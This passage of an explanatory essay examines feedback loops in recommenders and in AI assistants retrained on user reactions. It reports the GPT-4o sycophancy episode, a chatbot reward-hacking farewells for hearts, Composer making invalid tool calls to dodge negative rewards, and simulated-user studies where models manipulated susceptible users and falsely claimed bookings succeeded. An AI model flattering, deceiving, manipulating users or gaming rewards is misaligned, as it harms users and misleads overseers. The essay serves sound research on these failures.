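This uncertainty affects any study that relies on click records. Suppose a recommender shows a user 50 sports videos and 50 music videos in one month, and the user clicks on 25 and 10 of them. The next month it shows 80 and 20, and the user clicks on 40 and 4. The user clicks on half of the sports videos and a fifth of the music videos in both months, but sports rises from 71% to 91% of the clicks. That rise could look like a growing interest in sports even if the user has not changed.

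A record of what the recommender showed is enough to correct this error, but not to tell whether the user's tastes have changed. If the user later clicks on 60% of the sports videos, either the user likes sports more or the recommender has become better at choosing sports videos. Both produce the same record. This is the identification problem of closed-loop control again, because the recommender chooses its input (the videos) according to the user's past output (the clicks).

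*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) adds the possibility that people are still finding out what they like. If a recommender always shows two kinds of content together, users can't tell which they enjoy. Their choices may shift as they learn, even though their underlying tastes are constant.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the recommender's memory independently of the user's experience. In the sleep campaign, the app could have saved each user's profile beforehand, then restored it afterwards for a random half of the treated users and a random half of the control group, with all learning stopped during the test. If treated users with restored profiles still watched more than control users with restored profiles, the users had changed. If they didn't, the lasting effect was in the algorithm.

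To find out how their tastes had changed, the app could then show everyone the same random selection of new videos, so that any differences in choices would have to come from the people. Changes of this kind are feasible on a large scale. In the Netflix experiment in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), researchers replaced randomly chosen recommendations with titles from a particular category for five weeks, in eight groups of about a million users each. If the gap between treated and control users closed once both had tried each kind of video separately, the treated users had probably only learned something about their tastes earlier.

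Each group would also need its own copy of the recommender. In an ordinary test, a small group gets the new system while most of the training data come from people who use the old one. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) argues that the measured effect then differs from the effect of giving the new system to everyone.

Such a test should be short, because it would make recommendations worse while it ran and the common menu might itself influence tastes. The exposure before the test would have to last for months to detect slow drift, and if the drift is real, the experiment would cause it in the participants.

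## AI assistants updated on their users' reactions

Companies that run AI assistants also train them on users' reactions, such as pressing thumbs-up, leaving a heart or accepting a suggested line of code. A single reaction normally doesn't change the model, because developers freeze its *weights*, or internal parameters, when they release it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says this is good for now, since hostile users could otherwise teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its initial training. The feedback loop closes when the company trains a new version on the collected reactions and releases it.

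The time between updates varies by a factor of about a thousand. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in the year after its launch, or roughly one every ten weeks. Cursor, a code editor, has updated one of its models about every two hours.

### One update to GPT-4o

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, and by Friday all users had it. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. On Sunday night the company responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT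 had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also included fresher training data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations.

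OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. Neither account reports an experiment that removes one change at a time, so the thumbs data remain a suspected cause.

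Changes that are harmless on their own can combine badly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and the user signal scores the flattering reply 0.4 higher.

| Weight on user signal | Primary signal's preference for honesty | Total advantage of the honest reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.08 |
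| 40% | 0.2 | −0.04 |

If the weight on users' reactions is doubled, or the primary signal's margin in favor of the honest reply is halved, the honest reply still scores higher than the flattering one. With both changes, the flattering reply scores higher, and testing each change alone would not have revealed this.

OpenAI tested the combined update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. In an *A/B test*, which compares users given a new version with the rest, people seemed to like the update. OpenAI released it because of those positive signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

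The A/B test was a weak check because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, along with preferences and usage. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should get more of them whether or not it gives better advice. The linear-quadratic controller had the same problem, since its measurements matched its predictions even though its gain was wrong.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised evaluations for sycophancy, more weight on hands-on testing, an optional early trial for volunteers and clearer announcements. These changes make a bad update easier to catch. OpenAI also planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when collecting and using feedback, which would instead change what the model is rewarded for in training. But satisfaction over months is slow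 to measure and hard to trace to any one response.

### What earns a heart

Meta has published a controlled test of the same kind of training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people leave on only about one in a thousand messages from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts. The reward also included scores for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3.

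| Weight on hearts | Hearts in live use | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The farewells are an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to raise its reward without doing what its designers wanted. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned this association, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. At the highest weight, it sometimes kept saying goodbye to users who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

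But farewells explain little of the gain. If messages with "bye" were still twice as likely to get a heart, two extra farewells per hundred messages would raise the number of hearts by about 2%, while the actual increase was 28%. Most of the increase probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues found by reading responses and using a program that rates sentiment. It was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

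Each version answered at least a million prompts. The 28% increase is well beyond what chance would explain, but the 9.7% increase is less certain. Its published 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one person may have sent many.

Before this experiment, the reward model had predicted changes in the rate of heart reactions across ten earlier chatbots with a correlation of 0.95. Han and colleagues suggest using its score to block releases that users would like less, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They found that the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals.

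One proposal is for a later design to count hearts only when the helpfulness score is high enough, rather than adding the scores together. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead predicts several user behaviours over different periods, so developers can see which behaviour a reward hack exploits and penalise it.

### Code suggestions retrained every two hours

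Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the reward with simple numbers: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

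0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible further edits elsewhere.

Cursor trains the model with a method called *policy gradient*. The model makes suggestions partly at random, and training then raises the probability of those that earned a positive reward and lowers the probability of the others. The calculation is valid only for data from the version being trained, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025.

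Jain reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers' activity was otherwise the same, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was mainly fewer unwanted interruptions. For instance, if the old acceptance rate had been 30%, rejections would have fallen by about 30%.

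If the model stops making suggestions in a certain kind of file, it gets no further data on whether programmers would accept them there. An early mistake could then persist, as with the shop that stopped promoting its product and saw no demand. The randomness in the training method makes this less likely, but only while the model still shows an occasional suggestion in such files.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), in each cycle Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from live use, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and runs a set of tests. It releases the new version if the tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours. In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the model's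 edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These are the company's own figures, and its posts on Tab and Composer give no margins of error.

Jackson and colleagues also describe two reward hacks. Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so a failed task with an invalid call could not earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by treating those examples as negative. In the second hack, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

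Both hacks let Composer end a task with, in effect, a reward of zero, an option that Tab has by design. Discarding an example has the same effect on a basic policy-gradient update as giving it a reward of zero. With Jain's illustrative numbers, a model that can end a task at zero should do so whenever its chance of success is below 25%. This is the right behaviour for an autocomplete model, but someone who asks an assistant to fix a bug wants an attempt or an honest refusal.

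Cursor argues that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also easier to catch, because people who are trying to get work done notice when a model fails them. That is plausible for code that they run, although programmers can also accept code with a fault that takes months to appear. User reactions did not protect ChatGPT's users in April 2025, because the people in the A/B test liked the sycophantic version.

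As tasks get longer, users react less often. Jackson and colleagues expect that users will return only every few hours to judge finished work, which should make each verdict clearer. But the model has to learn which of its many steps led to that verdict. In its post on Composer 2.5, Cursor calls this increasingly difficult because one attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

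Before the GPT-4o episode, researchers had studied how such training might go wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by language models. The simulated users gave its responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training then made responses like the approved ones more likely. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, gave similar results.

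In one setting that resembled therapy, some simulated users wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who would reward such approval. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to encourage those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from background information in the conversation, which described them as gullible or dependent. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

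A small share of susceptible users is enough because the model can learn to respond differently to each kind of user. Good advice to the other 98% earns the same reward as before, so any gain from the susceptible 2% raises the total. Such behaviour is also hard to find by sampling. If the model gave harmful advice to exactly 2% of users, a check of 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of finding none of it. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

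Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
- Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in one setting it led to a subtler problem. The assistant's booking tool always returned an error that users could not see, and without the filter it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter it stopped lying and learned to talk people out of booking.

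Williams and colleagues deliberately made the simulated feedback exploitable and chose situations in which they expected trouble. Their experiments therefore show that this training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often it would happen with real users. In the online games, the machine also steered people to its own optimum, but every participant had the same cost function.

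### Nightly lessons from polite users

Most of these experiments covered a few rounds of training, but *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small language models for up to a simulated year. Each day, a model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 purchases in a simulated online shop. Each night, training adjusted a small set of added weights using the attempts a judge had accepted. The model's score on 50 purchases it never trained on started at about 13 out of 100.

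When attempts were judged against the true outcome, the score reached 62 within a week, and one run stayed between 55 and 64 for the rest of the year. In five other runs, the model judged its own attempts after receiving the user's reaction. The average score across these runs peaked at 52 around day 6, was back at its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. None of the four designs for the added weights prevented the decline, including those meant to protect earlier learning.

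Kongsilp then used a separate model that did not change during the run to judge the users' reactions. When some simulated users did not get what they wanted, they thanked the assistant for trying and left, and the judge counted this as success. In three of five runs, one to three such mistakes on the first night reduced the score to between 0 and 3, where it stayed. There are few lessons early on, so each has a large effect. A model that has stopped completing purchases also produces no successes that could help it recover.

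A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. After two weeks, four of its five runs were at 53 to 60, close to the runs judged by the true outcome. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. The strict judge accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 under the true outcome, but Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open.

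In a second task, a customer-service agent changed bookings and orders in a database that customers could not see. The strict judge correctly recognized when customers were thankful, but the agent had failed the task in 80% of the conversations the judge accepted. Over 30 days of training on this feedback, a model with 1.7 billion parameters went from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. Training on the true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so user feedback cannot explain the whole decline. About three quarters of the training examples based on true outcomes came from airline tasks, and the model improved somewhat on these while its scores on the other tasks fell.

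These were very small models with simulated users, some of whom Kongsilp designed, and most conditions had only three to five runs. In the shop, the models mainly learned to complete a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out. The results may not apply to large assistants, but they show that a gain in the first week is poor evidence about performance in the second month.

Other work uses more of what users write. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that needs no separate judge. If a user complains "I said YES or NO only", the method shows the model this complaint with the original question and recalculates how likely each word of the earlier answer is. Training then discourages the words that have become less likely. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains a personal assistant through conversation and tests it on simulated users. One is a student who wants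 homework that does not look AI-written, so the assistant succeeds with this user by helping to deceive a teacher. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) proposes continual learning as a service for deployed agents. Assistants can also change without new weights, by storing memories or revising their own instructions, as Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* points out.

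### What carries over from control

The comparison with adaptive control is an analogy that neither OpenAI nor Cursor makes. It fits best for delay, which could make the MIT rule correct the same error twice. Jackson and colleagues give a similar reason for releasing new versions quickly: if the data come from an older version, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

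Fast updating also has drawbacks. Composer's reward is noisy even with fresh data, so it needs large batches, and the muscle-controlled cursors tracked worse when their decoders moved too far towards each noisy new fit. Some faults also take time to recognise. OpenAI needed about two days after its release, during which Cursor could replace Composer nine times. Cursor's engineers would then have to work out which version was the last good one.

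To limit change, Han and colleagues penalised their chatbot for moving away from the original model, using *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. In the ideal version of this method, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a flattering response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, and all other responses have a reward of 0. With β = 1, the flattering response's probability rises to 2.7%. If each later update penalises distance from the latest model instead of the original, the changes accumulate, and the probability reaches 60% after five updates. A penalty tied to the original model works more like projection, since it restricts the total movement and not only the size of each step.

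Tests that compare each version only with the previous one have the same weakness. If some quality fell by 0.1% with every five-hour update, each comparison would probably miss the drop, but after a month the loss would be 13%. Engineers need to track such quantities over long periods, as Cursor did with the rate of edits. At least some of them should be outside the reward, because training pushes up whatever the reward contains.

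The proofs do not carry over to AI assistants. An engineer can calculate a safe limit on the feedback gain for Rohrs's plant, but nobody has an equation for how millions of people will react to a change in an assistant's tone. The convergence theorem for repeated retraining assumes a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks do not have. Han and colleagues chose their weight on hearts by trying several values. Even if retraining converged, the result could be a sycophantic assistant, since such an assistant could be performatively stable if its users kept rewarding flattery.

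Rollback is easier for an assistant than for an aircraft, which may break up before anyone can switch the controller off. But rollback restores only the weights. It did not reverse the consequences for people who had acted on GPT-4o's advice that weekend, just as switching off X's algorithm did not undo the follows it had led to. If OpenAI had trained its next update on the thumbs-up ratings from those days, some of the sycophancy could have returned.
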